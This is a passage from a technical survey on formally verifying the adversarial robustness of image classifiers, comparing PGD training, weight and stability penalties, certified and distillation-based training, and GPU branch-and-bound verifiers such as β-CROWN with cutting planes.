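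Xiao and colleagues trained small ConvNets for MNIST at ε = 0.1, adding one change at a time to separate their effects. They started with PGD training alone, then added an L1 penalty, then set all weights smaller than 0.001 to zero. Finally, they replaced ReLUs that were nearly always on across the training images with the identity function, and those that were nearly always off with zero.

| Training | Proved robust | Unresolved | Unstable ReLUs | Mean presolve, seconds | Mean search, seconds |
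|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD alone | 19% | 77% | 1,518 | 651 | 2,970 |
| With an L1 penalty | 82.17% | 13.81% | 505 | 79 | 22 |
| With small weights removed | 89.13% | 5.80% | 503 | 19 | 12 |
| With little-used ReLUs removed | 91.58% | 2.87% | 278 | 10 | 6 |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each, because the solver was so slow. The other rows cover all 10,000 test images, with a limit of two minutes each. The solver proved more than four times as large a share of images robust when the network was trained with an L1 penalty, even though the time limit was one thirtieth as long.

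The four networks classified about equally well. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.17 to 98.94 percent, and PGD accuracy stayed at about 95 percent for all four. An attack would therefore have shown almost no difference between a network that the solver could hardly verify and one that it could verify on nearly every image.

The penalty cut the number of unstable ReLUs by two thirds, so sparsity and stability are not independent explanations. Removing the small weights afterward barely changed the number of unstable ReLUs (503, down from 505), but it made presolve four times as fast and roughly halved the search time. Since the search had almost as many units to split on, most of this gain presumably came from a second benefit of sparsity, smaller linear programs.

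Tjeng and colleagues' PGD-trained ConvNet has the same layers as Xiao and colleagues' network and averaged 546 unstable ReLUs. That is close to the 505 that Xiao and colleagues found with an L1 penalty and far below the 1,518 they found without one. Much of the stability in these PGD-trained networks seems to have come from the penalty.

Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) had similar trouble in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*. Their verifier gave no useful bound on adversarial error for any convolutional network they trained with PGD. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, PGD found an error of 52.94 percent on the standard network and 4.66 percent on the PGD-trained one, but the proven upper bound was 100 percent for both. The bound was also 100 percent for both kinds of training on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

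Dvijotham and colleagues could get useful bounds for PGD training only by switching to smaller, fully connected networks with an L1 penalty. Even then, the bounds they proved were worse at every time limit than those for a network they had trained to be verifiable. For that network, getting nearly the best possible bound took only 15 milliseconds per image.

Their verifier was incomplete, so a complete one might have succeeded where it failed. For one CIFAR-10 network, Mao and colleagues proved 0.62 percent of the images robust with interval arithmetic and 64.41 percent with a complete verifier. But Xiao and colleagues had difficulty verifying a ConvNet trained with PGD and no penalty even with a complete verifier, so a loose relaxation was probably not the only problem.

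### How certified training compares

PGD training does nothing directly to tighten a verifier's bounds, whereas certified training does.

Tjeng and colleagues compared the two on MNIST at ε = 0.1. The first three networks in the table are convolutional, and the third has more layers and ten times as many ReLUs as the first two. The certified networks were not all trained with the same relaxation.

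| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels ruled out | Mean time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ConvNet | PGD and L1 penalty | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Small ConvNet | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Large ConvNet | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| Two layers of 200 | PGD and L1 penalty | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One layer of 500 | Certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |

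On the small ConvNet, certified training left less than a quarter as many unstable ReLUs as PGD training with a penalty, and verification was almost 40 times faster. Even the large certified ConvNet took only about a third as long to verify as the small PGD-trained one. But certified training does not always make exact verification easy. The network with one layer of 500 ReLUs was the slowest of the five to verify, and about 60 percent of its units were unstable.

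The number of cases the solver explored varied widely between images. The mean was 750 on the PGD-trained ConvNet, compared with 1.9 on the certified ConvNet, but the solver settled at least half of the images on both networks without any splitting. On the PGD-trained ConvNet, it explored at least 3,529 cases for each of the hardest 5 percent of images, and at least 20,195 for each of the hardest 1 percent.

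Certified training also appears to fit the network closely to the radius used in training. Tjeng and colleagues recorded how many ReLUs they could not prove stable as they enlarged the input box. On the small certified ConvNet, this number rose sharply once ε passed 0.102, just beyond the training radius.

Mao and colleagues more recently compared training methods on a much larger network, with over 10 million weights. They tuned each method separately, then ran the same complete verifier for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares PGD training with interval bound propagation.

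| Data | ε | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| | | Interval bounds | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| | | Interval bounds | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | | Interval bounds | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
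| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| | | Interval bounds | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |

For the PGD-trained networks, "about 0%" means that the verifier proved none of the first 10 images robust before time ran out. Ten images are too few to rule out a verified accuracy of 10 or even 20 percent in any one row. But the result was the same in all four rows and on a fifth network for a larger collection of photographs, so these networks were much harder to verify than the certified ones.

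In the first comparison, both networks were trained at a radius of 0.2, and the L1 penalty on the PGD-trained network was five times as strong as the penalty on the network trained with interval bounds. The penalty was enough to make most images verifiable on the small ConvNet of Xiao and colleagues, but evidently not on a network of this size.

PGD training may well stop many ReLUs from switching without making the bounds tight enough to prove it. Mao and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces the number of switching ReLUs, but they counted switches by trying random changes, whereas a verifier has to prove that a unit cannot switch. On their certified CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, at least 0.97 percent of the units were unstable, and interval arithmetic proved that at most 1.26 percent were. They do not give such an upper bound for the PGD-trained networks.

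Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the network trained with interval bounds had an ordinary accuracy 21 points lower than the PGD-trained one. Combining the two methods narrowed this gap. With a weight of 99 percent on the PGD loss and 1 percent on the interval-bound loss, ordinary accuracy was 78.82 percent and verified accuracy was 64.41 percent. The interval-bound loss can be much larger than the PGD loss, so its small weight understates its role, and the training settings differed in other ways. Even so, the result suggests that a network can be trained mostly on PGD examples and still be verifiable, if part of its training also controls the bounds.

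### How standard training compares

Results on certified networks and weight penalties do not answer the original question of why a PGD-trained network should be easier to verify than a standard one. Few studies compare the two directly.

*Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (2024) compares an ordinary network with two PGD-trained ones, one trained at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.3. At a radius of 0.01, certified accuracy was 89 percent for the ordinary network and 99 percent for both PGD-trained networks. At 0.04, it was 29 percent for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 87 percent for the one trained at ε = 0.3. PGD training therefore increased the share of images that could be certified at 0.01, and training with the larger ε increased it at 0.04.

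Higher certified accuracy can mean that a network is more robust, easier to verify, or both. At 0.01, some of the ordinary network's failures may be real adversarial examples. At 0.04, the 29 percent figure is probably low mainly because the bounds are loose, since PGD training at 0.1 should have made the network robust on far more images than that.

The 2017 searches are less open to this objection. Reluplex finished a search only when it found the exact distance, long or short, so robustness alone did not raise a network's count.

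The advantage at a fixed radius does not necessarily carry over to other kinds of change. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) let an attacker choose a few pixels and set them to any value. They ran 750,000 queries on each network, based on 10 images, using two incomplete verifiers. One, DeepZ, tracks some of the dependence between units, and the other is plain interval arithmetic.

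| Data | Verifier | Standard network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepZ | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| MNIST | Interval arithmetic | 89.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepZ | 54.3% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Interval arithmetic | 13.0% | 14.4% |

The figures are the shares of queries that the verifier proved. PGD training made little difference, lowering the shares slightly on MNIST and raising them slightly on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, DeepZ proved at least 85 percent of the queries on each of the four networks that had some form of certified training.

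These results are only a loose guide to exact verification. PGD training usually defends against small changes to every pixel rather than large changes to a few. A complete verifier might also rank the networks differently. The networks in the study ranged from 1,400 to 8,448 units, so the standard and PGD-trained ones may have differed in size.

In a separate experiment, Das and colleagues gave every network seven layers of 200 units and measured how often a verifier could reuse part of one proof for another query on the same image. This works when the range of values that the first proof covers at some layer contains the range for the new query. Reuse generally worked less often on the standard and PGD-trained networks than on those with certified training, so the PGD-trained networks again behaved more like the standard ones.

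The 2026 solver competition included a benchmark for comparing how training affects verification. According to Ladner and colleagues, it uses a short time limit and a single architecture with seven layers of 250 ReLUs. Its networks are trained with standard training, interval bound propagation or set-based training, the last two of which are meant to make verification easier. None is trained with PGD. Adding PGD-trained networks, with and without an L1 penalty, would allow a direct test of the 2017 observation on far more than ten images.

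## Training changes that cut verification time

An L1 penalty makes ReLUs stable only as a side effect. Xiao and colleagues also added a penalty that acts directly on unstable ReLUs, and later researchers have gone much further in tailoring networks to their verifiers. These changes usually lower ordinary accuracy. They also produce a different network than PGD training alone would, which limits what we can learn about PGD training from the proofs.

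### A penalty on unstable ReLUs

A unit is stable if l and u, the lower and upper bounds on its input, have the same sign, so a natural measure of stability is the sign of l times the sign of u. But gradient descent can't use this product, because it is flat except where it jumps between −1 and 1. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute:

penalty = −tanh(1 + u·l)

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the penalty is low when u·l is large and positive, and high when u·l is large and negative.

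| l | u | u·l | Penalty | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.94 | Stable |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.64 | Unstable |
| −2 | 2 | −4 | 0.995 | Unstable |

The trainer sums the penalties over all units, multiplies the sum by a small weight, and adds the result to the usual loss on PGD examples.

The penalty acts mainly on units that are already close to stable, because the slope of the curve determines which units change most. If u decreases slightly, the penalty falls about 15 times as fast for the unit in the second row as for the one in the third, where the curve is almost flat. The penalty also favors stabilizing a unit by moving whichever bound is nearer zero. For a unit with l = −0.2 and u = 1, raising l lowers the penalty five times as fast as lowering u by the same amount.

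### Bounds cheap enough for training

Solving linear programs is practical when verifying one image, but training requires bounds for every image on every pass through the training set, and Xiao and colleagues made 70 passes on MNIST. They instead used interval arithmetic, which requires only matrix multiplications and lets gradients flow back through the bounds to the weights.

Interval arithmetic identifies every unstable unit, meaning one whose input can take both signs, because the range it computes for the input always contains the true range. It also classifies some stable units as unstable, and the penalty may then constrain them for no benefit.

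Xiao and colleagues reduced these errors by canceling terms that two units share. Suppose an input z runs from 0 to 1, two hidden units receive 2 + z and 2 − z, and a unit in the next layer adds their outputs. Plain interval arithmetic gives ranges of 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, so it puts the sum between 3 and 5. But both hidden units are always on, so the sum is always 4. The improved version multiplies the weights of successive layers wherever the unit between them is always on, so that z cancels before the program computes the range.

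The improved bounds help most in the later layers. In the third layer of an MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the exact verifier found an average of 32 unstable ReLUs, compared with 43 for the improved bounds and 70 for plain interval arithmetic. But the improved bounds use more memory. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues had to train with 16 images at a time instead of 128, and they used plain interval arithmetic for their larger networks.

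The tighter bounds helped more at larger radii. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, verified accuracy was nearly the same with the tighter bounds as with the plain ones. At ε = 0.3, it was 80.68 percent with the tighter bounds. With the plain bounds it was 76.70 percent, which was lower than without the penalty.

### How much time the penalty saved

The next table compares small ConvNets trained without and with the stability penalty. All of them also had the L1 penalty and pruning.

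| Data | ε | Unstable ReLUs | Mean search, seconds | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58% → 94.33% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45% → 89.79% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% |
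| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% |

Excluding presolve, the search became 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. With presolve included, the total time fell by a factor of 2.4 to 3.0 on MNIST and 1.3 to 2.6 on CIFAR-10. Each timeout counts as only 120 seconds, so the averages understate how long the unpenalized networks took to verify.

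The savings in verification time are far smaller than the worst-case theory would allow. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that each ReLU that becomes stable halves the worst-case number of cases. At ε = 0.1, the penalty removed 177 unstable ReLUs, which would divide that number by about 10⁵³. The search became only 13 times faster, because the solver had never needed to examine more than a tiny fraction of the cases.

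A heavier penalty saves more time. With about four times the weight used in the table, the MNIST network at ε = 0.1 had 16 percent as many unstable ReLUs as the unpenalized one, and the solver verified it 65 times faster, but its ordinary accuracy was one percentage point lower.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that networks can lose so many unstable ReLUs because most networks have more capacity than they need. Networks seem to have less spare capacity on CIFAR-10, where the researchers suggest that a robust classifier may need more unstable ReLUs.

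### Which network the proofs are about

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, verified accuracy rose from 7.09 percent without the penalty to 20.27 percent with it. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to faster verification, which let the solver finish more proofs within the time limit. The penalized network may not be more robust than the original. Its exact robust accuracy lies between 20.27 and 22.74 percent, and the original's lies between 7.09 and 31.28 percent, so the penalty could have raised robust accuracy by up to about 16 points or lowered it by up to about 11.

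The MNIST results at ε = 0.1 are clearer. The unpenalized network's exact robust accuracy is at most 94.45 percent, and the penalized network's is at least 94.33 percent. The penalty therefore lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

A proof about the penalized network is useful to a developer who plans to use that network, but much less useful to a researcher who wants to know how much robustness PGD training provides. The L1 penalty, the pruning and the stability penalty all changed the weights, and the solver can't determine what the network's robust accuracy would have been without them.

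### Rewarding consistent behavior

The stability penalty depends on bounds for one particular radius. The training method in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, which appeared at a 2025 AI conference, doesn't use bounds at all. It looks for an altered image on which the units behave differently from how they behave on the original, then trains the network to reduce the difference:

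1. A search like PGD takes ten steps through the box to make the units' behavior as inconsistent as possible.
2. For each layer, the trainer lists the inputs to all units on the original image and on the altered one. It compares the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are proportional and lower if they point in different directions.
3. The trainer adds up the similarities, giving more weight to layers with fewer units, and subtracts a measure of how much the network's outputs differ.
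4. It multiplies the result by a constant β and subtracts it from the classification loss on the original image.

Cosine similarity is only a rough substitute for counting switches. If two units' inputs change from (1, 0.1) to (1, −0.1), the second unit switches off, but the similarity is still 0.98. If they change from (1, 1) to (1, 0.01), neither unit switches, but the similarity is only 0.71. The search can also miss switches that occur elsewhere in the box, whereas interval arithmetic flags every switch that can occur, along with some that can't.

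The researchers trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and tried to verify them at three radii, using 1,000 images with a limit of two minutes each. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues. The table includes TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on the original and altered images. TRADES is a useful comparison because the new method has a similar penalty.

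| Network | Training | Proved at 0.1 | Proved at 0.2 | Proved at 0.3 | PGD accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ConvNet | PGD | 95.0% | 86.7% | 35.5% | 83.3% |
| | TRADES | 96.6% | 89.5% | 29.4% | 93.1% |
| | Consistency | 97.2% | 92.2% | 60.1% | 91.3% |
| Large ConvNet | PGD | 87.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 91.3% |
| | TRADES | 94.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 92.2% |
| | Consistency | 96.6% | 46.3% | 0% | 91.9% |

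Adversarially trained networks became much harder to verify as the radius grew. On the large PGD-trained ConvNet, the share of images proved robust fell from 87.8 percent at ε = 0.1 to 0.2 percent at ε = 0.2. Accuracy under PGD attack fell only from 97.6 to 95.5 percent, so a loss of robustness is unlikely to explain the drop in proved images. The share of stable units fell from 69 to 10 percent. Consistency training kept 69 percent of the units stable at ε = 0.2 and more than half at ε = 0.3, but still no image was proved robust at the largest radius.

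The small ConvNet's result at ε = 0.1 is surprisingly good for PGD training. Xiao and colleagues got only 19 percent on a network with the same layers, trained with PGD alone at ε = 0.1. The later network was trained with a larger radius and checked with a newer verifier, and either could explain much of the improvement. PGD training without an explicit stability penalty can evidently be enough for a small network at a radius well below the one used in training.

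The paper also tested the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues, but that comparison is less convincing. On the small ConvNet at ε = 0.3, the verifier proved 7.0 percent of the images robust, whereas Xiao and colleagues had achieved 80.68 percent with the same layers, radius and time limit. Almost 98 percent of the units counted as unstable, compared with about 2 percent in the original work. The new test may have left out the L1 penalty and pruning that Xiao and colleagues used with the stability penalty.

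Consistency training can also be combined with PGD training. The researchers trained the large ConvNet with both losses for 200 passes and then with PGD alone for another 200. At ε = 0.2, the verifier proved 83.4 percent of the images robust, compared with 0.2 percent when the network was trained with PGD throughout. Ordinary accuracy was 0.4 points lower.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers fine-tuned the same ordinary network with each method and adjusted the settings until the ordinary accuracies were close. They then tried to verify 200 images at 2/255, allowing three minutes per image.

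| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | PGD accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165,000 weights | Standard | 77.6% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| | PGD | 69.6% | 54.3% | 39.5% |
| | Stability penalty | 69.3% | 56.7% | 44.5% |
| | Consistency | 69.0% | 56.4% | 46.0% |
| 2.5 million weights | Standard | 84.2% | 10.0% | 0% |
| | PGD | 77.8% | 60.1% | 1.0% |
| | Stability penalty | 78.0% | 61.2% | 2.5% |
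| | Consistency | 77.0% | 66.7% | 25.6% |

When the smaller network had standard training, the verifier could prove robustness for about one in twenty of the images that PGD attacks failed to break. With PGD training, that share rose to nearly three in four, so PGD training made this network easier to verify as well as more robust. On the larger network, the verifier could prove robustness for only about one in sixty such images, even after PGD training.

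The benefit of consistency training depends on how much ordinary accuracy the developer gives up. When the larger network was tuned to 83.3 percent accuracy, the verifier proved only 1 percent of the images robust. In a 50-image test of the smaller network, raising β from 0 to 3 increased the proved share from 0 to 34 percent but lowered ordinary accuracy from 76 to 70 percent. Raising β to 9 made more units stable and halved the mean verification time, but it lowered ordinary accuracy to 66 percent and did not increase the proved share.

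### Training on the bounds themselves

The stability penalty uses interval bounds only to keep units from switching, whereas interval bound propagation applies the classification loss to the bounds themselves. Gowal and colleagues used interval arithmetic to bound how far each wrong label's score could rise above the true label's score anywhere in the box. They then trained the network to classify correctly even if all the wrong labels reached these limits at once. There may be no single image that produces that combination, so the loss is an upper bound on the true worst case.

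The worst-case loss is difficult to optimize from the start because the bounds of an untrained network are extremely loose. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with the ordinary loss and a radius of zero, then gradually increased the radius and the weight on the worst-case loss until both losses counted equally. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with their method, compared with 8.5 seconds for PGD training and 1.5 seconds for standard training.

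They then checked the networks with the MILP formulation of Tjeng and colleagues, allowing ten minutes per image. If the check ran out of time, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as not robust.

| Data | ε | Proved by interval arithmetic | Proved with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
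| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |

In most settings the exact solver added less than one point, because training had already made the crude bounds nearly tight. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 the solver added almost six points, so exact checking was still worthwhile.

In practice, the loosest relaxations have worked best for training, although tighter ones might be expected to train better networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smoother, more continuous losses that loose relaxations produce.

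Training with interval bounds greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. At 8/255, the network trained this way classified 49.49 percent of them correctly, compared with 79.67 percent for the PGD-trained network.

### Learning from a network that resists verification

Recent certified training recovers some of this accuracy by mixing PGD examples with interval bounds. Two methods published in 2026 add knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate an already trained teacher network. In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained network, which is accurate and hard to attack but nearly impossible to verify. The student has the same architecture, and interval bounds in its training loss keep it verifiable.

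De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to match the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer. For each feature, it uses a weight α to blend the student's value on an attacked image with the student's interval bounds over the box. It then penalizes the blended bound that is farther from the teacher's value on the original image.

Suppose the teacher's feature is 1, the student's feature on the attacked image is 1.2, and the interval runs from 0 to 5. With α = 0.1, the blended bounds are 1.08 and 1.58, and the penalty is the square of the larger difference, 0.58² ≈ 0.34. Using the full interval would give a penalty of 16, most of it possibly due to loose bounds. A small α therefore lets the student learn mainly from attacked images while still penalizing loose bounds somewhat.

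Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, match the teacher's output probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimizes

(1 − α) · D(teacher on the original image, student on the attacked image) + α · interval-bound loss

where D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

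The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80 percent to the true label and 5 percent to another, the first term is smallest when the student's scores for these labels differ by ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8. With plain labels, the loss keeps falling however large the difference becomes. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother and so helps certified training.

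Each network was tested with AutoAttack, and the images it still classified correctly were then run through a series of increasingly strong verifiers, ending with the complete search of α,β-CROWN. This search could take up to 400 seconds per image, and the overall limit was 1,000 seconds.

| Data | ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
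| MNIST | 0.1 | Teacher | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| | | Student | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| | | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| | | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

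"About 0%" again means that the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust. On MNIST, the students were almost as accurate as their teachers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's ordinary accuracy was about 20 points lower than its teacher's, but its accuracy under attack was only 5 points lower. The exact robust accuracy of every student in the table is within 3.4 points of its verified accuracy, while the teachers' exact robust accuracy is almost unknown.

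Even the student networks could be slow to verify. The full test set took about 13 minutes on MNIST at ε = 0.1, but three days on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

How much students benefit from a robust teacher is less clear. De Palma found a robust teacher essential for CC-Dist. But when Melis and colleagues replaced the AD-CERT teacher with one that had only standard training, the student's verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell just from 35.85 to 35.37 percent. Most of that accuracy must have come from the rest of the student's training.

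### Ordinary and verified accuracy since 2018

The table compares the published results for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Year | Ordinary, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with stability penalty | 2018 | 61.12% | 45.93% | 40.45% | 20.27% |
| Interval bounds | 2018 | 70.16% | 50.02% | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
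| AD-CERT | 2026 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

Training with interval bounds gave better results than the stability penalty on both measures and at both radii. However, the networks differed in size, and Gowal and colleagues trained some with up to 230,000 units, so the training method may not account for all of the improvement.

The two 2026 methods perform similarly, with CC-Dist higher in ordinary accuracy and AD-CERT slightly higher in verified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues trained both in the same setup at 2/255, AD-CERT's lead in verified accuracy grew to more than five points, because CC-Dist reached only 59.80 percent. They acknowledge that more tuning or a different teacher might narrow the gap.

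Since 2018, the best verified accuracy has risen by 15 points over the early interval-bound networks at a radius of 2/255, but by less than 4 points at 8/255. Melis and colleagues list a higher result at 8/255, 40.39 percent, for SortNet, which replaces the usual ReLU layers with distance functions that limit how much the output can change. SortNet's verified accuracy at 2/255 was only 56.94 percent.

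## Exact verification of larger PGD-trained networks

A MILP solver solves a linear program for every case it examines. On a network with thousands of ReLUs, this is so slow that the solver may examine only a few cases before it times out. The verifiers that handled larger PGD-trained networks kept branch and bound but replaced the linear programs with a simpler calculation that a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many cases at once.

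*Clip-and-Verify* compares two ways of tightening bounds within the same search. One round of tightening took 2.47 seconds with Gurobi, even when each linear program was stopped after ten steps. A GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds, making it about 880 times faster, and produced bounds that were almost as accurate.

### Bounds without linear programs

The calculation, called CROWN, puts one straight line above each unstable ReLU and one below it. If the unit's input b lies between l and u, its output f satisfies

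α·b ≤ f ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line is the sloping side of Planet's triangle.

The verifier starts from the formula for the margin and replaces every ReLU output in the last hidden layer with one of its two lines. It uses the lower line if the output raises the margin and the upper line if the output lowers it, so the result can never exceed the true margin. The formula now depends on the outputs of the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the replacement until only the pixels remain. It then finds the smallest value of this linear formula by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range lowers the formula.

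On the two-input network at ε = 0.4, the upper lines are (x1 + x2 + 0.8)/2 for h1 and (x1 − x2 + 0.8)/2 for h2. Substituting them into 1 − h1 − h2 gives

margin ≥ 0.2 − x1

which is at least −0.2. The linear program gave the same bound.

The slope of the lower line matters when an output raises the margin. Take another network on the same box, with

margin = 0.3 + max(0, x1 + x2) − 0.5·x2

With α = 1, the formula becomes 0.3 + x1 + 0.5·x2, which can be as low as −0.3. With α = 0.5, it becomes 0.3 + 0.5·x1, which is never below 0.1, so the network is robust. A version called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point.

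### The convex relaxation barrier

Better relaxations of each ReLU were not enough to let verifiers avoid branching. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that many of the fast verifiers of the time approximated one linear program, which relaxes every ReLU separately. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve that program exactly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some trained normally and some trained for robustness. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between the robustness that verifiers could prove and the robustness measured with PGD attacks.

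This is because relaxing each ReLU separately ignores how the units depend on one another. On the two-input network, h1 and h2 can each reach 0.8, but never on the same input, and no choice of lines for the individual units can capture that constraint. Splitting can capture it because fixing a unit removes that unit's relaxation.

Results from Davis and colleagues suggest that exact verification often depends on branch and bound. Of the 141 problems their verifier settled on an adversarially trained MNIST network, 107 required branching, and an attack or bounds computed without branching settled the other 34. On a larger adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 47 of the 93 settled problems required branching.

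### Splits and their multipliers

Fixing a ReLU on or off also restricts the inputs. If the unit in the last example is on, x1 + x2 must be at least 0, and the margin is exactly 0.3 + x1 + 0.5·x2. But the minimum of this formula over the whole box is −0.3, at x1 = x2 = −0.4, where the unit is off. If the verifier didn't enforce the restriction, splitting would have made its bound worse.

β-CROWN, published in 2021, handles the restriction with a multiplier β, which can be any number from 0 up. Since x1 + x2 is never negative in this case, subtracting β·(x1 + x2) can only lower the formula:

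margin ≥ 0.3 + (1 − β)·x1 + (0.5 − β)·x2

With β = 0 the bound is still −0.3. With β = 0.5 the formula is 0.3 + 0.5·x1, and the bound rises to 0.1, which is the true minimum.

Each split adds one multiplier, and the verifier optimizes the multipliers and slopes together by gradient ascent. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, used 20 ascent steps for their benchmark networks. If the ascent stops early, the bounds are looser than those from a linear program, but the GPU processes a whole batch of cases in the time a linear-programming solver needs for a few. The method is still complete, because once every unstable ReLU is fixed, the problem in each case is linear, and a case that still has a negative minimum contains a counterexample.

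Most verifiers of this kind compute the bounds l and u for the hidden units only once, before the search, because recomputing them for every case takes too long. With hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, the sizes in the small CIFAR-10 ConvNet, recomputing them can take 10 seconds per case. *Clip-and-Verify* instead uses the splits to shrink the input box and then reevaluates the stored linear formulas on the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds.

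*Clip-and-Verify* illustrates this with two inputs, x1 between −1 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 1, and two hidden units whose inputs are

b1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6

b2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7

At first b2 ranges from −13 to 5, so the second unit is unstable. If the verifier fixes the first unit off, then b1 ≤ 0, which is possible only if x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least 5/7. On this smaller box, b2 cannot exceed −2.7, so the second unit is always off and the verifier does not need to split it.

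The order of the splits also affects the running time. A standard rule in α,β-CROWN is to shortlist promising ReLUs, simulate a split on each, and choose the one that improves the bounds most. Davis and colleagues look two splits ahead during the first five rounds of the search, when a bad choice wastes the most work. This cut the average time from 11.3 to 8.9 seconds on the adversarially trained MNIST network and from 10.2 to 8.6 seconds on the larger CIFAR-10 network. It did not solve any additional problems on either network.

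### Cuts from a solver

GPU verifiers could also use cutting planes, a technique from MILP solvers. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every true solution satisfies but some fractional solutions of the relaxation violate. Adding it raises the lower bound while keeping the proof valid.

GCP-CROWN, published in 2022, runs a MILP solver on the verification problem and passes the cuts it generates to the GPU. Each cut gets a multiplier, just as each split does. The solver no longer has to finish the search, but it must produce useful cuts before time runs out. Zhou and colleagues found that it produced an average of 493 cuts for the harder images they verified on a small MNIST network, but none on much larger networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

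### Cuts from finished cases

BICCOS, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, gets its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has fixed units 1 and 3 off and finds that the margin in this case is always positive. Then no counterexample has both units off. Let z1 and z3 be the units' binary variables, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Any counterexample must satisfy

z1 + z3 ≥ 1

The relaxation may have allowed both variables to be 0.3, and the cut now excludes that. It applies to every other case in the search, including cases where the verifier has not yet split on either unit. (The network may well have both units off for some images in the box. The cut excludes those images because they are already known to be safe.)

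The same reasoning works for any finished case. The sum of the variables for units fixed on, minus the sum for units fixed off, must be at most one less than the number of units fixed on. With units 1 and 3 both off, this gives −z1 − z3 ≤ −1, which is the same cut.

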